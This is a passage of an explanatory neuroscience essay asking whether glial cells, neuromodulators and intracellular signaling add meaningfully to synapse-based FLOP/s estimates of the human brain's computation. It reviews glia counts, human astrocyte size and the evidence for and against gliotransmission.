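# Glia, neuromodulators and molecular signaling in estimates of the brain's computation

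## What synapse-counting estimates include and leave out

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry its fast electrical signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. Estimates of the brain's computing power have mostly focused on neurons, and in particular on synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. A synapse-counting estimate usually multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which signals cross them and by some number of operations per signal. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made one in 1989, and such estimates are still used. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes its value for a single human mind, 1e15 operations per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), from a report based largely on a count of this kind.

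Much happens in a brain besides signaling at synapses. Glial cells respond to neurons and release chemicals, other chemicals spread through whole regions, some neurons pass current directly to their neighbors, and complex chemical reactions occur inside every cell. Whether any of this is computation that a synapse-counting estimate leaves out depends partly on what the estimate already includes.

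### Neurons, spikes and FLOP/s

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that sends them. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms (ions) different inside and outside, which produces a resting voltage of about −70 millivolts across the membrane. If incoming signals push that voltage up to around −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses at the far end.

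When the spike reaches a synapse, it lets calcium into the axon's tip, which can trigger the release of small molecules called neurotransmitters. These drift across a gap of about 20 nanometers and bind to receptors on the receiving neuron, opening channels that slightly raise or lower its voltage. The expected size of this voltage change is the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and neuroscientists call these changes synaptic plasticity.

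A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. A graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do up to 1e14 FLOP/s. The estimates concern how many operations would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does, given suitable software and ample memory. Using this unit doesn't imply that neurons do floating-point arithmetic, and a very different design might need fewer operations.

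### The multiplication

The most thorough version is Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith divides the total into three parts, each in FLOP/s: *S* for standard neuron signaling, *L* for learning, and *O* for any other signaling mechanisms in the brain.

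Total = *S* + *L* + *O*

Standard neuron signaling means the sequence above, from spike to synapse to the next neuron's spike. The calculation below estimates the amount of signaling at synapses.

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
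| Total FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e17 |

The synapse count comes from the common textbook figure of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. A recently reconstructed cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex falls within that range, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or some 4,400 per neuron, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

The firing rate is more contentious. Several older estimates used 100 spikes per second, and the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use 1 to 10. He uses a lower rate because spikes require energy. Peter Lennie, a neuroscientist, calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives a higher limit of 3.1 spikes per second per neuron, above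 which the brain would use more energy than it normally does. Direct recordings give higher rates partly because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the top of the range would rise tenfold.

The low figure of 1 FLOP per signal treats a spike's arrival as a single addition of the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure starts from the 40 FLOP that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allotted to the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith rounds this up to 100 to cover anything else that might matter, such as randomness in how synapses release neurotransmitter.

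Determining when each neuron fires takes additional computation. Carlsmith allows from 100 FLOP/s per neuron, for a very simple unit updated every 10 milliseconds, to 1,000,000, for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the flow of ions through the membrane. For 1e11 neurons, the total is again between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

The table's estimates depend heavily on the assumption that a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. At one step per millisecond and 1 FLOP per synapse per step, the same synapses would need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s before any extra detail. This matters for the signals that the count omits, because several of them act continuously rather than in discrete events that can be counted.

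### How much plasticity the budget contains

Carlsmith's estimate includes some synaptic plasticity. He considers learning separately and guesses that it, too, fits within 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse. He bases this guess on existing models. Hebbian rules, in which a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the neurons on either side, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial networks, takes roughly twice as much computation as running a network with fixed weights. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables that change at different speeds. Carlsmith estimates, very loosely, that such a synapse takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a synapse with one variable.

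Strictly, adding equal ranges for synaptic transmission, firing and learning gives 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the inputs are too rough to justify the factor of three, and when he restates the estimate, his range of 1 to 100 FLOP per signal covers both transmission and some models of learning. Adding more for ordinary plasticity to the upper figure of 1e17 FLOP/s therefore probably counts it twice. The range allows for learning but doesn't describe how synapses learn, and Carlsmith calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method. If the molecules at a synapse implement something much more complicated than the learning models it covers, 100 FLOP might not be enough.

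Other estimates treat the synapse as fixed. Merkle multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 1e16 synapse operations per second, and made no separate allowance for changes in the synapses. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) describes the synapse in its own estimate as a "static, passive, device", but concedes that a proper figure should include the synapse's internal complexity, though it was unclear how large that complexity is. Simulations vary in the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues note that some use constant weights and others include rules that change the weights according to past spikes. Whether plasticity is an omitted signal therefore depends on the estimate.

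### The signals outside the count

Carlsmith's third term, "other signaling mechanisms", does not meaningfully increase his total. For comparison, a standard synapse connects two particular cells across a gap of 20 nanometers, and its fast receptors act within a small fraction of a second.

Glia are the brain cells that are neither neurons nor part of blood vessels. Astrocytes, the glia that feature most in this debate, are branching cells whose fine processes wrap around synapses and blood vessels. Their main known form of activity is a rise in internal calcium. Some of these calcium signals follow neural activity within a few hundred milliseconds and stay close to a single synapse, while others take seconds or longer and can spread from one astrocyte to the next.

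Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how groups of neurons respond, whereas a fast neurotransmitter passes one message to one cell. They include dopamine, serotonin and the neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules. Many diffuse well beyond the synapse (perhaps hundreds of micrometers for neuropeptides) and act through slower receptors, with effects that last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. Neuropeptides are also released rarely. One estimate is that a hormone-releasing nerve ending releases one packet for about every 400 spikes.

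Gap junctions are channels that join the interiors of two cells. Between neurons they form electrical synapses, which pass current in a fraction of a millisecond, usually in both directions, and can transmit voltage changes too small to cause a spike. Each junction directly affects only a single neighboring cell, but a chain of them can synchronize a group of neurons.

In ephaptic coupling, active neurons affect nearby neurons without a junction, by creating an electric field in the surrounding fluid that slightly shifts their voltage. The measured shifts are under half a millivolt, while a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire. These shifts arise from and act on groups of cells. It is less clear how quickly the effect operates on individual cells, though some slow waves that it might explain travel at about 0.1 meters per second.

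Signaling cascades are chains of chemical reactions that carry a signal from a receptor on the cell's surface to its effects inside. They typically take seconds, or minutes or more when they switch genes on. A cascade stays within one cell but can run from a single synapse to the nucleus. Carlsmith does not estimate cascades separately because he reasons that a process inside a cell can matter to the brain's performance only if it alters the signals the cell sends out. Most of what cascades do would fall under his estimates for learning and neuromodulation.

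(His list of other mechanisms also includes blood flow and some graded forms of signaling along the axon.)

### Two questions

People often confuse whether a signal affects what the brain does with whether reproducing it takes much computation. If an animal stops learning after researchers block a chemical, that is evidence that the chemical matters, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the FLOP/s needed to reproduce its effects. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith says explicitly that he is asking only whether these mechanisms add meaningfully to a compute estimate that already covers neuron signaling and learning.

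He guesses that they do not. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates 1e16 FLOP/s from synaptic events but says that including dendrites, neuromodulators and glia would raise the figure by orders of magnitude. Both positions could be compatible with the same view of how important glia are, but that importance is itself unsettled. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions, glia and neuromodulators among the features whose functional role remains poorly understood, and say that which details a faithful brain model needs is a central unresolved question.

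Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation spans a factor of 10,000. A signal that doubled the total would be a major discovery about the brain, but the change would be small compared with that uncertainty.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Anatomy shows which interactions are possible. An astrocyte whose process wraps a synapse could influence it, for example, and counting such contacts gives an upper limit on the number of local interactions. But the electron microscopy used to make wiring maps reveals little about which neurotransmitters, receptors and ion channels are present, so two synapses that look alike may behave quite differently.

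Slice experiments can show mechanism because researchers keep a thin piece of living brain in a dish, where they can stimulate one cell, block one receptor and record the result with a precision that is hard to achieve in a whole animal. But the setting is unnatural, since a slice has almost none of the constant background synaptic activity of a living brain. Carlsmith gives the example of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the order of two spikes a few milliseconds apart determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. Experimenters can elicit it reliably in a dish, but direct evidence for it in living brains is limited.

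Interventions in living animals show causation, which recordings alone cannot do because differently built circuits can produce identical activity. Researchers switch chosen cells on or off with either light-sensitive proteins (optogenetics), which work within milliseconds, or engineered receptors that respond to a synthetic drug (chemogenetics), whose effects last hours to days. A change in behavior then shows that the cells matter to it, but not necessarily that they process information, since cutting off a neuron's supplies would change behavior too. Standard experiments may also have broader limits. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied analogues of standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor in 2017, they found interesting structure in the data but no meaningful account of how the chip processed information, even though they could observe and manipulate it completely.

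Mathematical models and simulations show what is possible. A model in which astrocytes store memories shows that cells with the modeled properties could do so, but not that real astrocytes do. If a network performs a task without astrocytes, then the task does not strictly require them, though the brain may still rely on them for it. Models are useful for estimating computation because their FLOPs can be counted, unlike those of a slice of tissue. However, the count applies to one implementation of the model, and another may need fewer FLOPs.

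## How many glial cells there are and how human ones differ

For about half a century, neuroscientists generally believed that the human brain contained 100 billion neurons and a trillion glia. If that were right, an estimate based on counting synapses would cover the signals of fewer than one in ten brain cells.

The estimate of a trillion glial cells was wrong. *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) reviewed 150 years of cell counting and found that studies of stained tissue had always indicated about one glial cell per neuron in the whole brain, and a total of 40 to 130 billion glia.

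### Where the ten-to-one ratio came from

Von Bartheld and his co-authors trace the whole-brain claim from the Swedish neurobiologist Holger Hydén in 1960 to textbooks by Stephen Kuffler and John Nicholls (1976) and by Eric Kandel and James Schwartz (1981). Hydén probably generalized from parts of the brainstem, according to the blog Neuroscientifically Challenged. Some deep structures do have ratios that high. The thalamus, a relay station near the center of the brain, has about 17 glia per neuron, and the ventral pallidum, a small structure at the base of the forebrain, has about 12.

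Later authors copied the figure from one another. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes an informal 2007 survey in which most of the senior neuroscientists she asked thought the numbers were common knowledge, but none of them could name an original source. She says no such source existed, because nobody had directly counted the cells of a whole human brain until 2009.

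She also shows that existing evidence already made the ratio implausible. Glia outnumber neurons by less than two to one in the gray matter of the cerebral cortex, and neurons far outnumber glia in the cerebellum. Nearly all of the trillion glia would therefore have to fit into the remaining structures, which make up less than 10% of the brain's mass.

### Counting nuclei in a suspension

The count that overturned the ratio used the isotropic fractionator, a method Herculano-Houzel and Lent (2005) introduced in *Isotropic Fractionator* for whole brains and large regions. Cell density varies so much across tissue that a few samples under a microscope can give a misleading count. The fractionator removes this variation by destroying the tissue's structure.

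A researcher cuts out the region of interest, chops it up and grinds it in a salty detergent. The detergent dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole, and since almost every brain cell has one nucleus, counting nuclei amounts to counting cells. Stirring spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid. One dye makes all of them visible, and an antibody marks those containing NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons. The researcher then counts the nuclei in a small, known volume and scales up:

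Cells in the region = nuclei per milliliter × milliliters of suspension

Neurons in the region = cells × share of nuclei with NeuN

Suppose a region yields 100 milliliters of suspension with 10 million nuclei per milliliter, and 40% of the nuclei carry the neuronal marker. The region then had 1 billion cells, including 400 million neurons.

In 2009, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, reported 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons and 84.6 ± 9.8 billion other cells in the adult male human brain. Their neuron counts ranged from 78.8 to 95.4 billion, according to BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements.

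The 84.6 billion "other cells" include those of blood vessels, so the number of glia is lower. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, a study of hoofed animals that used the same method, treats the difference as small because vessels take up less than 3% of the volume of the human cortex. But the cells that line vessels are thin, so a small volume can contain many of them. The difference may therefore be larger, which would make the number of glia lower still.

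A more serious worry was that the fractionator might miss glia. In white matter from primate forebrains, researchers counted 73,000 to 90,000 nuclei per milligram with the fractionator and 75,000 to 92,000 with stereology, which counts cells in systematically chosen samples of thick slices.

Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons* reported that Ben Barres, a glia researcher at Stanford, did not accept the new ratio and was convinced that at least 80% of human brain cells are glia. He based this on calculations from changes in DNA levels in the developing brain, but agreed that no published research had rigorously established the ratio. With 86 billion neurons, his figure would require at least 340 billion glia, far above the range that von Bartheld's review found in the original evidence.

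The number of neurons is less certain than people tend to assume. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the usual figure of 86 billion can't be properly justified and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. Even the most extreme combinations of that range with 40 to 130 billion glia give ratios between 0.4 and 2.1 glia per neuron.

### Gray matter, white matter and the cerebellum

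Published ratios for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, still seem to disagree, with some above three to one and others below two to one, mainly because they cover different tissue. Gray matter contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of the synapses. The white matter beneath it consists largely of axons and the glia that insulate them, with few neuronal cell bodies. Azevedo's "cerebral cortex" makes up 82% of the brain's mass, so it must include the white matter. The regional shares that BioNumbers lists from the same study give the following approximate numbers.

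| Region | Share of brain mass | Neurons | Other cells | Other cells per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with white matter | 82% | 16 billion | 61 billion | 3.7 |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69 billion | 16 billion | 0.23 |
| Rest of the brain | 8% | 0.7 billion | 7.7 billion | 11 |
| Whole brain | 100% | 86 billion | 85 billion | 1 |

If gray matter has fewer than two glia per neuron, its 16 billion neurons are accompanied by at most about 32 billion glia, and the cortex's remaining non-neuronal cells, roughly 30 billion, would be in the white matter. Stereology gives a similar ratio for gray matter. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) reports an average of 36 billion glia in the neocortex (nearly all of the cerebral cortex) of six people with a mean age of 89. Herculano-Houzel cites stereological estimates of 21 to 26 billion cortical neurons, which implies about 1.4 to 1.7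 glia per neuron.

Neurons are the large majority in the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain, but here the two kinds of count give conflicting ratios. The fractionator gives about four neurons per non-neuronal cell, while an older estimate, from 1992, gives at least 25 neurons per glial cell. In the rest of the brain, the 8% that includes the brainstem and the thalamus, the old ratio of ten glial cells to one neuron is about right.

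*Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types*, a review of work on surgically removed brain tissue, reports that the most common glia are oligodendrocytes, which wrap axons in insulation, and that astrocytes come second. Astrocytes therefore make up less than half of all glia, or fewer than about 42 billion cells. This upper limit matters for any estimate of the brain's computation that starts from the number of astrocytes.

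Humans don't have unusually many glia for a primate. Based on how cell numbers grow with brain size in other primates, Herculano-Houzel predicts that a 1.5 kg brain should have 112 billion non-neuronal cells, more than the human brain has. Across mammals, the number of these cells seems to depend on the amount of brain tissue. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* compares a 68-gram pig brain with a 62-gram bonnet monkey brain. The monkey has 3.8 billion neurons and the pig has 2.2 billion, but they have similar numbers of other cells (4.9 and 4.6 billion). So if human glia contribute something special, it probably isn't because of their number.

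### The size of human astrocytes

The better case that human glial cells differ rests on their size and shape. Nancy Ann Oberheim and colleagues proposed that astrocytes became more complex as the human cortex evolved (*Astrocytic complexity distinguishes the human brain*, 2006). By their figures, human astrocytes have three times the diameter of rodent ones and ten times as many main processes (the branches leaving the cell body). Oberheim, Takano and colleagues gave detailed measurements in *Uniquely Hominid Features of Adult Human Astrocytes* (2009).

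Their human tissue came from operations on 30 patients aged 4 to 69. Of these, 23 had drug-resistant epilepsy, six had tumors and one had an abscess. The team used only tissue from outside the main site of disease that looked normal under the microscope. They concede that a diseased brain, especially an epileptic one, may have more widespread changes, though astrocytes from the abscess patient looked much like the others. Tissue collected after death was unsuitable because it had lost the cells' fine detail.

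The researchers stained protoplasmic astrocytes, the common type in gray matter, for GFAP, a protein in the cell's internal skeleton. They measured 50 human cells and 65 mouse cells, each set from six or seven individuals. The human cells averaged 142.6 micrometers across their longest axis and the mouse cells 56.0, a ratio of 2.55. Human cells had 37.5 main processes on average, against 3.75 in mice. Chimpanzee astrocytes fell in between, at 81.7 micrometers, but all came from one 55-year-old animal.

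GFAP staining misses the fine branches that reach synapses, so the team fired dye-coated metal particles into slices to fill neighboring astrocytes with different colors. In both species, each astrocyte occupied its own territory and overlapped little with its neighbors. The overlap was larger in humans, averaging about 205 square micrometers compared with 12 in mice, but the human figure comes from only ten cells in two patients.

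### How many synapses lie within one astrocyte's territory

The often-repeated figure from this paper, that a single human astrocyte covers up to 2 million synapses, is an extrapolation. Oberheim and colleagues started with published volumes of rodent astrocyte territories, which ranged from 14,700 cubic micrometers in the cortex to 85,300 in the hippocampus. They cubed the ratio of human to rodent astrocyte diameters to get a human volume about 16.5 times as large, then used published synapse densities of about 1.4 per cubic micrometer in rodents and 1.1 in humans.

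Synapses per human astrocyte = rodent volume × 16.5 × 1.1

The smallest volume gives 270,000 synapses, which is the lower end of their range. The largest gives 1.5 million. The published 2 million matches what one gets by multiplying the top rodent figure, 120,000 synapses, by 16.5 without allowing for the lower density in humans. It matters more that the largest volume belongs to hippocampal astrocytes, whereas the human cells came from the cortex. With the rodent cortical volumes alone, the same calculation gives about 270,000 to 420,000. (A sphere 142.6 micrometers across would hold around 1.7 million synapses, but few cells fill a sphere as wide as their longest axis, and the same shortcut would make rodent cortical astrocytes at least four times too large.)

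These are also numbers of synapses inside an astrocyte's territory, and nobody counted how many of them the astrocyte touches. Even an exact count of contacts would not show what the cell does with them. An astrocyte might respond separately to each of 270,000 synapses, or it might produce one slow signal that reflects their combined activity. Stained tissue would look the same in both cases, but a simulation would need to track 270,000 quantities in the first case and one in the second.

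Oberheim and colleagues find it "tantalizing" to suppose that the cortex's computing power grows with the size of these territories. They reason that a larger territory allows more complex processing in each unit. But larger territories also mean fewer astrocytes for a given number of synapses. If each astrocyte acts as a single unit, the human cortex has fewer units per synapse than the mouse cortex, and size alone doesn't show that each unit does more. Experiments that put human glia into mouse brains test the idea more directly.

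### Calcium waves and long fibers

The same study measured how fast calcium signals spread between astrocytes in living slices. The researchers loaded cells with calcium held in a light-sensitive chemical cage, released it in one astrocyte with an ultraviolet pulse, and timed the rise in calcium in its neighbors. With a drug blocking the neurons' spikes, the waves traveled at 36.3 micrometers per second in human tissue (23 waves from two patients) and 8.6 in mouse tissue (eight waves from three animals), a ratio of about 4.2. The paper also reports that mouse waves travel at less than a fifth of the human speed, but this compares mouse slices with the drug to human slices without it, where the speed was 43.4 micrometers per second (seven waves from one patient).

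At 36.3 micrometers per second, a calcium wave takes about four seconds to cross an average human astrocyte, far longer than a signal takes to cross a synapse. The waves began with an artificial burst of calcium, so the experiment shows that human astrocytes can carry them but not how often they do so in a working brain.

Oberheim and colleagues found two astrocyte types in rodents, three in rhesus and squirrel monkeys, and four in chimpanzees and humans. Rodents lack the interlaminar astrocyte, which other researchers had already described in primates. It sits in the top layer of the cortex and sends fibers about a millimeter into the layers below. When the team applied ATP, which cells use as both fuel and a signal, increases in calcium spread along these fibers.

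The other, which the team named the varicose projection astrocyte, appeared only in humans and chimpanzees. It is found in the deep layers and has up to five long fibers, with a small swelling about every 10 micrometers. These cells were sparse but present in samples from all 30 patients. The researchers suggest that the cells communicate over long distances, but had too few of them to test whether the fibers carry calcium signals.

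### Astrocyte networks across the mouse brain

Ordinary mouse astrocytes can also form long-distance links by passing molecules from cell to cell through gap junctions. Cooper, Selles and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocytes connect specific brain regions through plastic networks*, mapped these links across the whole mouse brain. Their tracer joins connexin 43, a protein that forms astrocytes' gap junctions, to TurboID, an enzyme that tags nearby molecules with biotin. A harmless virus delivers the tracer's gene to a chosen region, where a genetic switch restricts the tracer to astrocytes.

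Molecules that pass through the altered junctions pick up the biotin tag and carry it into other astrocytes. The researchers then stain the biotin, make the brain transparent and image it in three dimensions. A stained astrocyte far from the injection must have received molecules from the injection site, usually through a chain of other cells.

The astrocyte networks linked particular distant regions, including some in opposite hemispheres. Some of those regions have no neurons connecting them, as The Transmitter reported in *Astrocyte networks span large swaths of brain*. Most of the connections disappeared in mice engineered without astrocyte gap junctions, according to *Scientists Map Brain-Wide Astrocyte Networks in Mice*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. This suggests that the tagged molecules traveled through the junctions rather than drifting through the fluid between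 cells.

The networks can also change. The team trimmed the whiskers on one side of the mice's faces, which altered the signals reaching the brain regions that process touch. According to EARA's *Star shaped brain cells form long distance networks in mice*, astrocyte networks in those regions became smaller and connected with different astrocytes.

Science News' *Newly mapped brain networks link far-flung regions* reports that the networks' function is unknown, and the researchers have yet to work out which molecules move through them. Shane Liddelow, one of the senior researchers, cautions in Technology Networks' *Brain support cells are doing more than we thought* that human networks may not link the same regions. The tracer shows where molecules ended up, but astrocytes could leave the same stain whether they share fuel with a distant region or send it information. The whisker experiment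 fits either possibility, since a region with less sensory input may also need less fuel.

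## How astrocytes sense and influence synapses: evidence from cells and brain slices

Biologists almost universally accept that astrocytes detect what neurons release. They have argued for decades about whether an astrocyte that detects a signal between two neurons at a single synapse then releases something that changes how those neurons signal afterwards.

### One signal around the tripartite synapse

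Up to 90% of synapses in the mouse cortex have an astrocyte process beside them, according to Wahis and Holt's *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation* (2021). In 1999 Alfonso Araque and colleagues introduced the term "tripartite synapse" for the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the astrocyte process around them.

Glutamate, which carries most of the brain's fast signals, is the simplest example. When a spike releases glutamate into the synaptic gap, the astrocyte starts absorbing it within milliseconds, according to the review *ASTROGLIA*. Some of the glutamate also binds to receptors on the astrocyte's surface. According to *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling* (Cheli, Angeliu and Paez, 2026), these receptors switch on an enzyme that makes a small molecule called IP3. IP3 opens channels in the endoplasmic reticulum, a compartment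 where the cell stores calcium, and calcium flows into the rest of the cell.

Jillian Stobart and colleagues reported in 2018 that some astrocyte calcium signals follow neuronal events by about 120 milliseconds. Calcium increases that involve the whole cell last for seconds.

The calcium may then cause the astrocyte to release substances that act on neurons, a process called gliotransmission. *What do we know about gliotransmitter release from astrocytes?* (2014) describes two proposed routes. Vesicles, small membrane packets filled with transmitter, could fuse with the cell's surface as they do in neurons, or the transmitter could leave through channels in the membrane. The released transmitter can act on the sending neuron, making its next spike more or less likely to release transmitter, or on the receiving neuron, changing how strongly it responds.

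Savtchouk and Volterra (2018), in *Gliotransmission: Beyond Black-and-White*, say that signaling from astrocytes to neurons takes from hundreds of milliseconds to several minutes. A fast synapse takes one to several milliseconds. Any effect that goes through the astrocyte therefore comes too late to alter the signal that started it and can only change later ones.

How astrocytes detect glutamate depends on the animal's age. Much of the early work concerned a glutamate receptor called mGluR5, but Cheli and colleagues report that astrocytes make much less of it after the first three weeks of life, and that it contributes little to calcium signals in the adult brain. Adult astrocytes keep another glutamate receptor type, mGluR2/3, which accounts for about half of the calcium responses that electrical stimulation evokes in one hippocampal pathway. It responds mainly to bursts of activity and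 less to single stimuli. Slices from very young animals may therefore show a fast, sensitive pathway that adults mostly lack.

### Early results in culture and slices

In 1990 Ann Cornell-Bell and colleagues found that astrocytes in a dish reacted to a neuronal signal with repeated rises in calcium. Two groups reported in 1994 that calcium rises in cultured astrocytes could activate neurons. Critics dismissed these results as artifacts of cell culture. Savtchouk and Volterra, who defend gliotransmission, concede that the criticism may have some merit, because astrocytes change which genes they use when they grow in a dish.

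Brain slices keep the cells closer to their normal arrangement. In 2007 Pascal Jourdain and colleagues electrically stimulated single astrocytes in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Tiny spontaneous currents briefly became more frequent in a nearby neuron, which indicates that the endings contacting it were releasing more transmitter. The increase disappeared when the researchers filled the astrocyte with part of the tetanus toxin, which cuts proteins that vesicles need to fuse with the membrane.

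In the best-known slice experiment, Christian Henneberger and colleagues (2010) studied long-term potentiation (LTP), the lasting strengthening of a synapse after intense activity. They recorded from synapses that connect neurons in the CA3 region of the hippocampus to neurons in the CA1 region. They used a glass pipette to fill an astrocyte with a solution that held its calcium steady, which blocked LTP at nearby synapses. Bathing the slice in D-serine, a molecule that helps activate one type of glutamate receptor, restored LTP completely. LTP also failed when the team stopped the astrocyte from making D-serine or gave it the toxin.

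LTP disappeared completely, and D-serine in the bath restored it to normal. In this experiment, at least, the synapses seem to have needed enough D-serine but not its release by the astrocyte at a particular moment or place, so a simulation could reproduce the effect with a constant D-serine level.

### The case against gliotransmission

Also in 2010, Cendra Agulhon and colleagues reported that LTP at the same type of synapse was normal without the astrocytes' supposed calcium signal. Their study relied on IP3R2, the version of the IP3-controlled calcium channel that astrocytes were thought to depend on. In 2008, Jeremy Petravicz and colleagues had found that deleting IP3R2 removed most of the calcium signals they could detect in astrocytes.

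Agulhon's team tested mice without IP3R2 and mice whose astrocytes carried a foreign receptor that allowed a drug to raise calcium only in those cells. Neither abolishing nor increasing the calcium signals affected excitatory transmission or synaptic plasticity, according to UNC School of Medicine's *Dr. Ken McCarthy's lab publishes in Science*.

Eight years later, two of Agulhon's co-authors, Fiacco and McCarthy (2018), set out the broader case in *Multiple Lines of Evidence Indicate That Gliotransmission Does Not Occur under Physiological Conditions*. They accept that researchers can make astrocytes release transmitters, but doubt that astrocytes do so in a healthy brain. Many of the positive results came from poking the cells, forcing large changes in their voltage, releasing caged calcium inside them, or bathing a slice in drugs that act on many cell types. Studies that used gentler methods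 and altered only astrocytes tended to find nothing.

Defenders often explain those negative results by saying that gliotransmission requires calcium signals with exactly the right timing and location. Fiacco and McCarthy reply that the methods that do produce gliotransmission use strong, indiscriminate stimulation, so the timing and location can't need to be so exact. This seems to be their best argument. They also cite the absence of calcium waves spreading between astrocytes in healthy tissue, and they think the D-serine hypothesis has collapsed.

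Critics have also questioned whether astrocytes have the transporter proteins needed to load glutamate into vesicles for release. *Lack of Evidence for Vesicular Glutamate Transporter Expression in Mouse Astrocytes* points out that most of the evidence for these transporters came from antibody staining, which can label the wrong protein. Sloan and Barres (2014), in *Looks Can Be Deceiving*, discuss an experimental flaw in studies that had seemed to show vesicle release. The dispute that followed was over whether genetic changes meant for astrocytes had also affected other cells. *Functional Astrocyte Heterogeneity and Implications for Their Role in Shaping Neurotransmission* cites a study that found no relationship between astrocyte activity and a slow current in neurons that researchers had taken as a sign of glutamate from astrocytes.

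*Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* (2012) proposes a compromise in which calcium triggers gliotransmitter release only when inflammatory molecules are also present. Gliotransmission would then be real but occur mostly in injured or diseased tissue.

### The replies

The main reply is that mice lacking IP3R2 still had calcium signals. The early studies looked at the astrocyte's cell body and thick branches. Later researchers used better sensors and found many calcium signals in the thin outer branches, where astrocytes make most of their contact with synapses. These signals largely persisted without IP3R2. Savtchouk and Volterra cite imaging in which the cell body accounted for no more than 3% of an adult astrocyte's calcium activity.

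They therefore accept Agulhon's data but conclude only that one form of LTP doesn't need calcium released through one type of channel. A different form of LTP at the same CA1 synapses, which depends on the neuromodulator acetylcholine, did disappear in mice without IP3R2.

They also question whether the foreign receptor produced the right kind of signal. It raised calcium steadily for minutes, whereas natural signals consist of many short, local rises. In one experiment, repeated rises made astrocytes release transmitter several times, while one long rise produced a single episode of release.

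On the missing transporters, they argue that surveys of gene activity can overlook proteins that are scarce but important. For example, astrocytes have far fewer cannabinoid receptors than neurons, yet deleting the receptor from astrocytes altered synaptic plasticity, while deleting it from neurons did not. Scarcity could also mean that only some astrocytes release glutamate. *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS* (de Ceglia, Ledonne and colleagues, 2023) reports such a subgroup. If it is small, a measurement averaged over all astrocytes could easily miss it. Savtchouk and Volterra both co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent test of their argument. Fiacco and McCarthy were likewise assessing a debate that their own 2010 result had helped to start.

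Savtchouk and Volterra conclude that gliotransmission may involve tens of different mechanisms, varying with the circuit, the animal's age and the type of stimulation. This is plausible, since LTP turned out to vary in much the same way. But this variety also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because almost any negative result can be blamed on testing the wrong circuit or using the wrong stimulus. The negative studies are strong evidence against the idea that astrocytes everywhere respond to individual synapses by quickly releasing glutamate, but much weaker evidence against slower effects or effects limited to certain astrocytes and transmitters.

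### How local the calcium signals are

Aude Panatier and colleagues reported in 2011 that astrocytes could respond to single synaptic events. Minimal electrical stimulation can also produce a small calcium rise in one axon and the astrocyte branches next to it, but not in the rest of the astrocyte. Savtchouk and Volterra describe three-dimensional imaging, including in awake mice, which showed that most of an astrocyte's calcium activity consists of frequent, brief, local events that occur independently of one another.

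At the other extreme, norepinephrine, a neuromodulator associated with alertness, raises calcium throughout an astrocyte and in nearly all the astrocytes in view at once. A simulation would need to track the local events separately only if they affect the neurons.

Cheli and colleagues list, as one of the main gaps in current knowledge, how local and cell-wide signals combine. It is also unknown whether an astrocyte's output grows in proportion to its calcium or switches on above a threshold.

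### How norepinephrine weakens hippocampal synapses

The most complete account of a signal passing through astrocytes concerns this cell-wide response. *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in May 2025) reports experiments on slices of hippocampus from adult mice. Neurons in the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem structure, release norepinephrine through much of the brain. For about 80 years, neuroscientists had assumed that norepinephrine changes synapses by acting on neurons.

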